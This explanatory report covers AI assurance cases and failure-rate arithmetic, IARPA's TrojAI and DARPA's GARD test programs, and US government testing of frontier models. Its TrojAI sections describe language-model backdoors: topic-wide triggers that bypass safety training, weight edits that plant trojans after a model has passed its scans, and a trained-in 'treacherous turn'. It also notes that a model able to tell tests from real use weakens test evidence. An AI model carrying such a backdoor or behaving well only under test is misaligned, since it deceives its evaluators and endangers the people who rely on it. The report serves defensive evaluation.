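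The framework's main addition to MITRE's process is a required acceptance step. MITRE's process informs decision-makers but leaves open whether they will accept the remaining risk. Under the framework, the team decides at the start how the case will be accepted, and the system cannot enter the maintenance phase until the top-level case has been accepted.

The framework also adds an assurance case, whose argument has to connect the test results to the claim. The team can use reports from existing safety, cybersecurity and performance reviews as evidence, so it might not have to repeat tests for each office.

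However, the framework doesn't set the criteria that determine how strict the gate is. It prescribes no acceptable error rate, risk assessment method or particular roles, so that programs can fit it to their own rules. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) describes a similar gap across the armed services, each of which decides what sample sizes, statistical methods and adversarial tests an assurance case needs. If the Navy wanted to adapt an Air Force program for predicting engine failures to ship turbines, its testers would start from scratch, with no obligation even to read the Air Force's assurance case.

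### One claim with invented numbers

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on an AI-enabled replica of British airspace, names the usual building blocks of an assurance case. The table applies them to the hospital robot. All the details in it are invented.

| Building block | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Goal claim | The robot is safe enough to take vital signs on two named wards. |
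| Context | Software version 3.2, adult patients, day and night shifts |
| Strategy | Argue separately for each serious hazard. |
| Property claim | The robot records the wrong patient on fewer than 1% of visits. |
| Evidence | 299 test visits with no wrong patient |
| Assumption | The test visits resemble real ones, and the result of one does not affect another. |
| Justification | The hospital accepts a 1% limit because a nurse checks every reading before treatment. |

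The number 299 comes from a short calculation. Suppose the robot's true failure rate is exactly 1%. The chance that it gets through *n* independent visits without a failure is then 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The team wants that chance to be at most 5%, so that a robot this bad would rarely pass:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 visits. If it wants to allow one failure, it has to add the chance of exactly one failure to the chance of none:

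0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 473. Allowing two failures takes 628 visits.

"95% confidence" here means that a robot with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this robot has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on what the team knew about the robot before the test.

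A short test can easily reject a good robot. The table below gives the chance of passing each version of the test.

| True failure rate | No failures allowed in 299 visits | One failure allowed in 473 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |

A robot whose failure rate is half the limit would still fail the 299-visit test almost four times in five. An office that can afford more visits should consider them, especially if a failed test would delay a useful system by months.

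The team has to choose the number of visits and permitted failures in advance. Suppose it plans 299 visits, sees one failure and then continues to 473 in the hope of passing the longer test, which allows one failure. A robot with a 1% failure rate then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. The team might still report 95% confidence, but the real figure would be closer to 92%.

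A sound test result may still allow too many failures. At 100 visits a day, a 1% failure rate means an average of one wrong patient a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need 29,956 visits without a failure, or about 300 days of testing.

For this reason the design of the system matters as much as the tests. Suppose the robot makes two identity checks and lets the wrong person in only if both fail. If each fails on fewer than 1% of visits and the failures are independent, both will fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 visits. The team can have at least 90% confidence in that combined figure if it tests each check on 299 visits and sees no failures. But it also has to argue that the checks are independent. If both rely on the same camera, they may well fail together in a dark room.

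### What breaks the inference

The calculation assumes that every test visit has the same chance of failure as a real visit. Suppose the team tests only on a bright, modern ward, but a quarter of real visits are on an older ward where the robot picks the wrong patient 5% of the time. Even if the robot never fails on the modern ward, its overall failure rate is 1.25%, which is above the limit. The claim should name the wards, and the test should cover each in proportion to its share of real visits.

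The trials also have to be independent. If the team visits each of 30 patients ten times, it may learn much less than it would from 300 independent trials. In the worst case, the robot either always recognizes a given patient or never does, so the team has only 30 trials. Thirty trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 9.5%. The same problem arises for the vehicle-spotting program if the test set contains thousands of frames from a few drone flights.

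A model update is harder to deal with because the evidence comes from the old version. If the vendor changes only the battery display, the team can reasonably argue that the old visits still count, but if the vendor retrains the part that recognizes patients, those visits are no longer enough on their own to support the claim. The new version may be better on average and still fail with patients the old one recognized.

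Repeating the original test is a useful check for new faults only if the vendor has not trained the model on the test cases. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets procedures for operational testing of AI, requires an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data and that testers do not show to the developers. Each detailed failure report reveals some of the hidden test data to the vendor, so an office that expects monthly updates will need enough to last through them.

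### How the process goes wrong

A requirement such as "the robot shall identify patients reliably" doesn't specify anything testers can measure. MITRE's plan calls for testable requirements, but a requirement with a numerical limit can be testable in principle and still impractical to test. Verifying a limit of one error in a million visits, for example, would take about three million visits without a failure. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) therefore calls for testers to be involved while the requirements are being written, to make sure that each one has a practical test program. Before agreeing to the price of a test, the office could ask the center to state in the contract the number of trials for each requirement.

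Omitting a hazard is harder to prevent, because a well-argued assurance case can still leave out the thing that goes wrong. The robot team found some of its risks only on the second pass, when it examined the completed system. A team that works only from the vendor's documents could miss the same ones. A team can make such omissions less likely by watching the system in use, interviewing its future operators, and paying someone outside the team to look for failures that the case does not cover, but these steps cannot prove that the list of hazards is complete.

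The plan also fails if nobody revisits it. An office may install a vendor's update without review because the system already has an accepted assurance case. Both MITRE and Kapusta and colleagues call for a change protocol to prevent this, but someone must have the authority to hold back the update and the money to repeat the tests.

Monitoring may be weak in practice. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI project each. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, and four said no requirements for the project matched the department's principles for responsible AI. Ten projects are a small sample, since the department had reported 378 as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

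### Use and official status

There appears to be no public account of a program that has used the 2025 framework to produce an accepted assurance case. The framework was a proposal in a research paper, not a policy. Kapusta and colleagues wrote that programs would need more detail about the steps and how those steps fit existing policies before applying it.

The general idea has had more success. The Department of Defense (2025) recommends assurance case arguments in its September guidebook on testing autonomous systems. *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, a presentation by its chief of responsible AI (Johnson, 2025), also lists "documenting an assurance case" among the uses of the department's toolkit for AI projects.

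Policy then shifted toward faster deployment. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate where they slow fielding. It calls for the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. A new board can waive requirements that do not come from a statute, and the AI office must bring existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The strategy does not mention assurance cases, so it neither adopts the framework nor forbids it.

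The 30-day target makes a full case very hard to complete. Running 299 trials in 30 days means about ten a day, which is easy for software in simulation but difficult for a robot on a hospital ward. Review and acceptance also take time. Courtney reports that the services routinely need three to six months or longer just to authorize software for their networks.

Other directives have done the opposite. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that presidential directives of June 2026 require testing, evaluation, validation and verification for national security AI. Congress had already ordered the department, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), to complete a standard assessment framework by June 1, 2027, and to assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028, seven months later. The law requires test procedures, performance standards and documentation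 but does not mention an assurance case.

The department may also lack the people to do this. The office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). For now, an Army office can ask for an assurance case and cite official guidance, but it cannot assume that a department-wide standard will supply the method and the acceptance criteria, so it should put them in its own contract documents.

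### General-purpose models and agents

The hospital robot has one job, so a team can list its uses and count its failures. A general-purpose model can draft a letter, write software or advise on a diagnosis, depending on the request. The January strategy calls for giving such models to three million military and civilian personnel, and no team could discover the assurance needs of every use.

MITRE proposes assuring each use of a model, because it considers assuring a model in general not very useful and perhaps not even feasible. For example, an office could build a case for a model that summarizes maintenance reports, with known users and a limited set of documents. The developer's general safety tests would be part of the evidence, but the office would still have to measure how often the summaries leave out a dangerous fault. This approach works if the office can restrict the model to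 that use. If staff can type anything into it, they will soon use it for work outside the scope defined in the plan.

Failures are also harder to count in summaries than in the robot's work, where it either records the right patient or does not. Two engineers may disagree about whether a summary has left out something important, so the team has to write grading rules and check that different graders reach similar results. Otherwise, the results of the 299 trials could depend on how lenient the grader is.

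AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks in many steps, add another difficulty because small error rates compound. If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious error at each step, and the errors are independent, only about 61% of 50-step tasks finish without one. A low error rate per step is therefore weak evidence that the agent can complete whole tasks reliably. The team should test complete tasks and include the software and data that the agent can reach, because a mistake matters more if the agent can delete files than if it can only read them.

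Official test guidance has been slow to cover these systems. The Department of Defense's operational test manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, and its developmental test guidebook left most of the subject to later editions. Courtney proposes matching the effort to the risk. Chatbots and administrative automation would get a 72-hour automated check, and only safety-critical systems, such as those used for targeting, would need a full assurance case. That would make the 30-day target easier to meet, but the product category can be a poor guide to risk. An administrative agent with access to personnel records may do far more damage than a chatbot built on the same model.

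Researchers are trying to adapt the method. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites earlier work on "dynamic" safety cases for frontier models and on a safety case for the risk that a misaligned AI manipulates people. A dynamic case would suit frequent updates better than a document that a committee approves once, but each new version would still need evidence. If a model can tell a test from real use, that evidence would be weaker, because the model's behavior in tests might not match its behavior in real use.

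There is still little proof that assurance methods work, even for simpler systems. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried their method on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing. They found early signs that the method was usable and could identify problems, but said larger and longer studies were needed. They also cite a finding that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence of usability or effectiveness.

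The easiest claims to support about an agent may be those about what the surrounding software allows it to do. Engineers can use ordinary security tests to check that an agent has no permission to change a medical record. But it would take an impractical number of trials to show that an agent with that permission almost never misuses it.

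## Testing AI for defense and intelligence programs

Test results are much stronger evidence in an assurance case when the testers had no stake in the system passing. Defense and intelligence research programs therefore usually have some organizations build a method, such as a scanner for sabotaged models, and an independent team test it. The test team prepares the test cases, keeps most of them secret, chooses the measures, runs the builders' software on its own computers and reports the scores.

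The Army office could do the same for its vehicle-spotting program by having a laboratory film separate flights and return only a score. This would cost more than accepting the vendor's figures, because the office would have to pay for footage that nobody may train on.

Two research programs worked this way. TrojAI, run by the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, looked for malicious behavior hidden in trained models. GARD, run by the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, looked for defenses against inputs that deceive a model. Nearly all their experiments predate 2025 and used models far smaller than today's, so the scores are out of date. The test designs and the ways the scores misled people still matter to anyone commissioning a test.

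### How TrojAI tested for hidden triggers

A trojan, or backdoor, is behavior that someone trains into a model to stay dormant until a trigger appears. For example, a saboteur could train the vehicle-spotting program to ignore any truck with a yellow square on its roof. The program would pass every ordinary test, because no test image contains a yellow square.

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started work in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022. The agency wanted tools that could inspect a finished model, because a buyer often cannot see the vendor's training data, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Teams led by ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton developed the methods. IARPA lists four testing partners, and the final report names 36 people on the test teams: 12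 from APL, 11 from NIST, seven from Sandia and six from the Software Engineering Institute.

The program ran in rounds, each on a different kind of model. A typical round worked like this:

1. The test team trained a large set of models and put trojans in about half of them. Over the whole program it produced 19,264 models.
2. It published some of the models for the builders to learn from. It kept a test set and, in most rounds, a further holdout set secret.
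3. Each builder packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, and sent it to NIST. A team could submit about every 12 hours.
4. NIST ran the detector on the secret models, inside a virtual machine with no network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard.
5. The test team ran selected detectors on the holdout set to see whether builders had tuned them to the test set through repeated submissions.

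NIST did not send the secret models to the builders and ask for answers, because they might have examined difficult models by hand. The program needed tools that worked automatically.

The team rejected models that were not accurate enough, because if the trojaned models had been less accurate than the clean ones, a detector could have scored well just by spotting bad training. It left out 28,235 models that either missed this standard or were surplus, which is more than it used. Officials budgeting for a similar test should expect to train many models that go unused.

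### What the TrojAI scores show

The builders settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast, but it worked less well as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes much more computing time, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach.

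The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table lists the best trigger-inversion result in six of the rounds.

| Round | Kind of model | Models in the secret test set | Best ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classification | 100 | 0.91 |
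| February 2021 | Image classification | 288 | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 504 | 0.95 |
| August 2022 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |

The perfect score in the last row is limited evidence of accuracy because it covers only 12 models. A detector that misjudges one model in ten would still get all 12 right about 28% of the time.

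Half the models in TrojAI's test set had trojans, probably a far higher share than a buyer would encounter. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a test set like TrojAI's, nine out of ten alarms would be correct. If only one vendor model in 1,000 had a trojan, about one alarm in 112 would be correct. The detector might still help an office decide which models to examine more closely, but an alarm alone would not be enough reason to reject a vendor.

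**Calibration.** At first the program scored detectors by cross-entropy, a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability a detector assigned to the correct answer. A detector that always answers 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 per model. The penalty is 2.3 for being 90% sure of the wrong answer and 6.9 for being 99.9% sure. In August 2020, one detector from Indiana University ranked models better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.71, but its average penalty was 6.19, about nine times that of always answering 50%, because it was often certain of the wrong answer.

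Builders responded by spending much of their time adjusting their probabilities, and some capped them to avoid the worst penalties. The program eventually made ROC-AUC the main measure. That was reasonable for comparing research methods, but ROC-AUC does not measure calibration. A detector that gives every clean model a 90% chance of having a trojan and every trojaned model 95% has a perfect ROC-AUC, but an office that used it to reject everything above 50% would reject every model. Officials should ask for the error rates at the threshold they will use.

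**Test data too close to training data.** The test team ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. Many detectors that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, although one team's detectors became more general over time. Within the February 2021 round, detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones. They did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so there was little sign that builders had learned the test set by submitting repeatedly.

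Small, local triggers were also harder to find. In September 2022, accuracy on trojaned models fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was an Instagram-style filter over the whole image. In the February 2021 round, detectors struggled most with less accurate models, but in the 2022 round they struggled with the more accurate ones. The settings the team studied in the 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, and it analyzed about 300 of them. A detector can therefore have a high average score and still fail on whole groups of models.

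Ordinary models sometimes learn bad shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. An attacker can exploit these "natural trojans" much like planted ones, and detectors often confused the two, which led to false alarms. The distinction matters to the Army office mainly if it wants to accuse somebody of sabotage, because a program that ignores trucks with yellow roofs is dangerous whether or not someone planted the flaw.

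**Removal.** In its last year, the program also scored attempts to repair models. Its measure, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removes by the share of normal accuracy that survives:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

If a repair cuts a trigger's success from 95% to 5% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.947 (the share of the trigger's success removed) × 0.9 (the share of accuracy kept) = 0.85. One SRI method scored 0.94 on image models. Even so, Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. When a clean replacement is available, replacing the model is probably safer than repairing it.

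### Language models and agents

Reese and colleagues warn that large language models make traditional trojan detection obsolete and computationally infeasible. The perfect scores of April 2024, which seem to contradict this, came from a round whose trojans were easy to detect. Each had a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response phrase, and the test team included a model only if its triggers worked more than 95% of the time.

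The Software Engineering Institute also tested detectors on models with less reliable triggers, which may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. In the language model round, the institute took the best detector from each of the four teams with perfect scores and ran it on models whose triggers all fell below the 95% standard. Results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did little better than guessing. The experiment used only 12 such models, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result is still good reason not to trust a scanner tested only on reliable triggers.

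In 2025, researchers at the institute also edited language models so that a whole topic, such as computer science, triggered the hidden behavior, rather than a particular phrase. That behavior could include ignoring safety training. A scanner that searches for a suspicious string of words would miss this kind of trigger.

The test team got better results when it already knew the trigger. It trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to recognize when a trojan was active. Their average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the model gave its malicious response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could come at any later point. These classifiers learn from examples that contain the trigger, so they could help an engineer study a known trojan but not find an unknown one.

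APL's distinct contribution was its work on agents. Chace Ashcraft, an APL member of the test team, and a co-author planted a trojan in one player of a multi-agent pursuit game by retraining it with an altered reward. The evaluation team also looked for a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until it can gain by misbehaving. No agent developed one naturally in the team's simple simulated worlds, but the team could easily train one in. The absence of natural cases is weak evidence about modern agents, which use language models and have far more options. The ease of training one in is more relevant to a buyer, because good behavior during a test cannot rule out sabotage by someone with access to the training.

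Sandia was the only national laboratory on the test team. As part of their joint analysis, the test teams examined whether combining detectors works better than choosing the best one. Combinations of detectors from different builders did better than combinations from a single builder. But the gains on the test set did not always carry over to the holdout set, so an office that buys several scanners should also test the combination on new models.

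TrojAI has ended. Its manager told SIGNAL Media that the teams had produced more than 150 publications and that outside researchers were using the data as a standard. The program did not cover speech models, advanced reasoning models or agents built on language models. Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations have a dedicated red team or certification body test models before critical use, and that organizations also check where a model came from and monitor it after deployment.

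### GARD: defending against deceptive inputs

An attacker who cannot tamper with a model's training can still look for inputs that fool the model. Someone might compute a colorful pattern that stops a vehicle-spotting program from detecting a truck, print it and lay it over the truck. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, a 2019 call for proposals, sought defenses against broad classes of such attacks and better ways to evaluate those defenses.

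DARPA's *GARD* credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research for the program's shared test resources. Armory, the testbed, runs repeatable attacks against a model. Many of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, and Armory also uses data from MITRE, according to DARPA (2021). Other organizations, including Intel Labs and Georgia Tech, built defenses.

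Each test had a scenario that specified what the attacker wanted, knew and could change. In a "white-box" attack, the attacker knows the model. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker has to practice on a different model, which the evaluators held back for this purpose. An "adaptive" attacker also knows about the defense and tries to get around it.

Armory's *Scenarios* gives baseline scores from 2020 and 2021. Each defense only compressed the image or video, which can blur out the fine detail an attacker has added.

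| Test | Accuracy without attack | Under attack | Under attack, with compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images, one faint pattern added to every image | 93% | 6% | 40% |
| Overhead images, a visible patch | 93% | 23% | 21% |
| Video, faint changes to frames | 92% | 0% | 81% |
| Video, the same attack with stronger changes | 92% | 0% | 23% |
| Video, a border covering 10% of the picture | 92% | 0% | 3% |

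Compression looks excellent in the third row and useless in the last. A vendor could truthfully report only the third row, even though an attacker could defeat the defense by increasing the attack's strength. The 40% in the first row probably also makes compression look better than it is, because the evaluators designed that attack against the undefended model, and an attacker who knew about the compression might do better. The video tests used only 100 clips each, so the true value of the 81% figure could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 87%.

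Defenses can reduce a detector's performance even when nobody attacks. In a test of object detection in satellite images, a task close to the Army office's, an attack using a patch of 75 by 75 pixels cut the detector's precision score from 0.284 to 0.071. Compression, used as a defense, raised the score under attack only to 0.094 and lowered the score on normal images to 0.232. With this defense, the office would lose almost a fifth of its normal performance and gain very little protection.

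In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, evaluators digitally placed adversarial patches over green screens in photographs of real scenes to imitate printed patches. The strongest attack made the detector identify the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without compression.

These baselines were starting points for the builders, not the program's best defenses. DARPA's program page describes the tools and datasets but gives no final scores, so officials cannot tell from it how much the program's own defenses improved on compression.

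### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Earlier evaluations of defenses against adversarial patches were inconsistent and incomplete, and researchers often judged a defense by how accurately it found the patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 defenses against 13 patch attacks on 11 object detectors, using 94,000 images. It showed that the detector's precision on the attacked object was a better guide to how well a defense worked. An Army office testing a program that finds trucks should therefore measure how well the program still detects them when a patch is present.

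It is also unclear whether these attacks work outside the laboratory. DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield remain largely unknown. A printed pattern may fail in rain or at an odd angle, but an enemy could combine it with jamming or a computer intrusion, which laboratory tests usually leave out.

DARPA's current program, SABER, aims to build a red team that can attack complete military systems. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that the plan includes four exercises over nine months and repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. The work is recent. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and Kitware (2026) announced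 a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Until the exercises produce results, an office should treat laboratory attack scores as a list of weaknesses to check rather than a forecast of how often an enemy would succeed.

### The four layers of testing a fielded system

TrojAI and most of GARD tested models in isolation. A fielded system also includes cameras, radios, other software and people, and any of them can make the system fail even if the model is good. The Defense Department's AI office divides testing into four layers.

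| Layer | What testers ask | How the vehicle-spotting program could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the model give the right answers on data it has not seen? | It misses trucks in snow. |
| System integration | Does it still work with the rest of the equipment? | The drone compresses its video, and small vehicles disappear. |
| Human use | Can operators understand its output and use it well? | Analysts stop looking at areas that the program marks as empty. |
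| Operations | Does the unit do its job better in realistic conditions? | The enemy learns what the program misses and hides vehicles accordingly. |

A team normally works down this list because finding a bad model on a computer is cheaper than finding it in an exercise with 200 soldiers. But a system can pass one layer and fail the next. If the model finds 95% of vehicles in clear footage and the drone's radio link ruins a fifth of the footage, the system may find only about 76% of the vehicles.

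The Pentagon's test guidance follows the older division between developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing, the subject of the department's 2025 guidebook, helps engineers find and fix problems while they build a system, so it mainly covers the model, its integration and early trials with users. By law, operational testing is a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether typical military users can rely on the system. The 2024 manual for this stage comes from the Pentagon's operational test office, which lost much of its staff in 2025. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, so an office that wants an operational test of a language model or an agent has to write much of the plan itself.

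Shared tools can reduce the work of testing the model layer. Besides the GARD software, the department's AI office has paid for a collection called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. Lincoln Laboratory wrote one of its central parts, MAITE, a set of common interfaces. With MAITE, testers can combine a dataset, a model and a measure from different suppliers without rewriting each one. IBM adapted GARD's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox for the same collection. These tools mostly test models that interpret images. Engineers who use them don't have to write attacks and measures again for every project, but each project still needs representative footage and a decision about what error rate is acceptable.

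### Testing with the people who will use the system

Many tests leave operators out. Even the GARD scenarios assumed that a human was watching passively or not at all, and they allowed any attack that a person would not notice at a quick glance. Such tests cannot measure whether an attentive analyst would have caught the problem or a tired one would have made it worse.

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) reports a Lincoln Laboratory experiment in which people played a cooperative card game with two AI partners, without being told which was which. One partner followed rules that programmers had written, and the other had learned the game by reinforcement learning. The teams' scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred the rule-based partner and generally disliked the other. A test that recorded only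 scores would have missed this preference, which matters because soldiers who dislike a system may switch it off. However, a card game is very different from combat, and today's models can explain their actions far better than the 2021 agent could.

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses developed a nine-item questionnaire to measure such reactions in people who have used an automated system (Wojton, Porter and colleagues, 2020, *Initial Validation of the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST)*). In trials with military-affiliated and civilian groups, the answers reflected two separate things: how well people felt they understood the system and how well they thought it performed. If analysts trust the vehicle-spotting program but do not understand it, they may need training. If they understand it and think it performs badly, the vendor may have to improve it. The questionnaire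 measures only what people think, and high trust in a bad system is a failure, so testers also have to record whether users accept wrong answers and reject right ones.

### What a pass is worth after the model changes

Retraining a model after a test can invalidate security results as well as performance results. Reese and colleagues describe a method for planting a trojan in a finished language model by editing its weights directly, using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. The method often worked nearly 100% of the time and barely affected normal performance. A saboteur could add a trojan to a model after it had passed every scan, and the usual accuracy tests would probably not detect the change.

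A scan result applies only to the exact file that the testers examined. The laboratory can record a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and the office can check it before installing the model. This takes little effort and catches any substitution between the test and delivery, but it cannot show whether an official update is safe. Systems that keep learning from outside data are harder to check, because the office would need to control the incoming data and repeat the scan after each round of training. GARD included a traffic sign system that learned this way, and evaluators supplied it with poisoned data equal to 1%, 5% or 10% of the training set.

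## Testing frontier models for national-security risks

TrojAI's testers knew the right answers because they had planted the trojans themselves. It is harder to test whether a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available) could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Only people who know how the weapons work can grade the model's answers, and much of what they know is classified. So for some tests, developers need government specialists, including staff at the national laboratories.

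### Why some tests need classified knowledge

Suppose a model gives a detailed, confident answer to a question about nuclear weapon design. A physicist who has read only the open literature may not be able to tell whether the design would work. A weapons designer could tell, but explaining any mistake to the model's developer might reveal a secret. The test questions are sensitive too, because a foreign weapons program could learn which problems to work on from a list of the questions designers find most telling. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites the sensitivity of nuclear information as its reason for working with the government on these tests.

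Testing for other risks depends less on secrets. In a hacking test, evaluators can see whether the model broke into the target computer. Much biological knowledge is public, but a beginner may lack the skill to use it, so a realistic test needs a working laboratory and volunteers. Classified knowledge can still help testers choose tasks that resemble a real threat. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR can measure a model's general abilities without classified knowledge, but they would need cleared staff and secure computers to grade an answer about a warhead.

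### How an evaluation works

Agencies publish little about their methods. In general terms, an evaluation goes like this:

1. The developer gives the agency access to the model, sometimes before release, and often supplies a version with reduced safeguards.
2. Specialists work out what a dangerous user would need from the model and write questions or practical tasks to match. Any classified material has to stay on secure computers.
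3. The evaluators run the tasks, preferably with several phrasings and with the tools a real user would have.
4. Specialists grade the results. They also need to know how well people do with only a search engine, because the risk from the model is the extra help it gives, which researchers call uplift.
5. The findings go to the agency and the developer, which may then change the model or its safeguards.

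An agency needs test results with a model's safeguards both on and reduced, because a refusal can hide what the model knows. In an invented example, a model refuses 97 of 100 dangerous questions, but answers 60 of them correctly once the developer turns the safeguards off. The 97 refusals show how well the safeguards work, and the 60 correct answers show what a user could get by tricking the model, or a thief by stealing it.

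A high score is better evidence about what a model can do than a low one, because a model may fail a task it is capable of if the testers prompt it poorly or stop too soon.

### CAISI, its taskforce and the May 2026 agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department, is the AI industry's main point of contact for government testing. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" (Hendrix 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). Most documents about the center's work use the old name.

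On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release and to do joint research. CAISI also renegotiated its earlier partnerships with developers. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That count shows that companies were cooperating, but NIST did not break it down by company or type of risk, or say how often evaluations led developers to make changes.

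NIST wrote that the agreements "support" testing in classified environments, which would also be true if most of the testing were unclassified. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* slightly overstated this by reporting that the models would undergo testing in classified environments. According to the center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job is to lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center coordinates with the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests.

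Part of this coordination happens in the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies. Evaluators from across the government may join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This is probably how a weapons specialist in one department can influence another department's test.

CAISI has little money for this work. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would pay for about 24 full-time equivalents at the average FFRDC cost of about $416,000 each.

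### What changed in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross that threshold and become "covered frontier models".

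The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the general public could wait longer. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window.

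The threshold covers only cyber capabilities. A model below it could still provide dangerous information about pathogens or warheads, so tests for those risks continue to depend on agreements like CAISI's. The order gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, only a consulting role, and does not name the Energy Department.

The administration finished the framework by early August but kept it secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy then sued and obtained 132 pages of records, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*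 (Marcus, 2026) found that the records revealed very little.

In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed a section about the testing agreements from its website in May, and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June. The next director resigned in July. Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish again, and Democratic Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked the commerce secretary to justify the changes.

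The halt was partial. NIST's page still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and in July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published preliminary findings on another, Kimi K3. In their tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Khanna complained in part that CAISI no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Officials who want to use an American model probably cannot rely on a public CAISI report, and should ask the developer whether the government tested that exact version and whether their agency may see the results.

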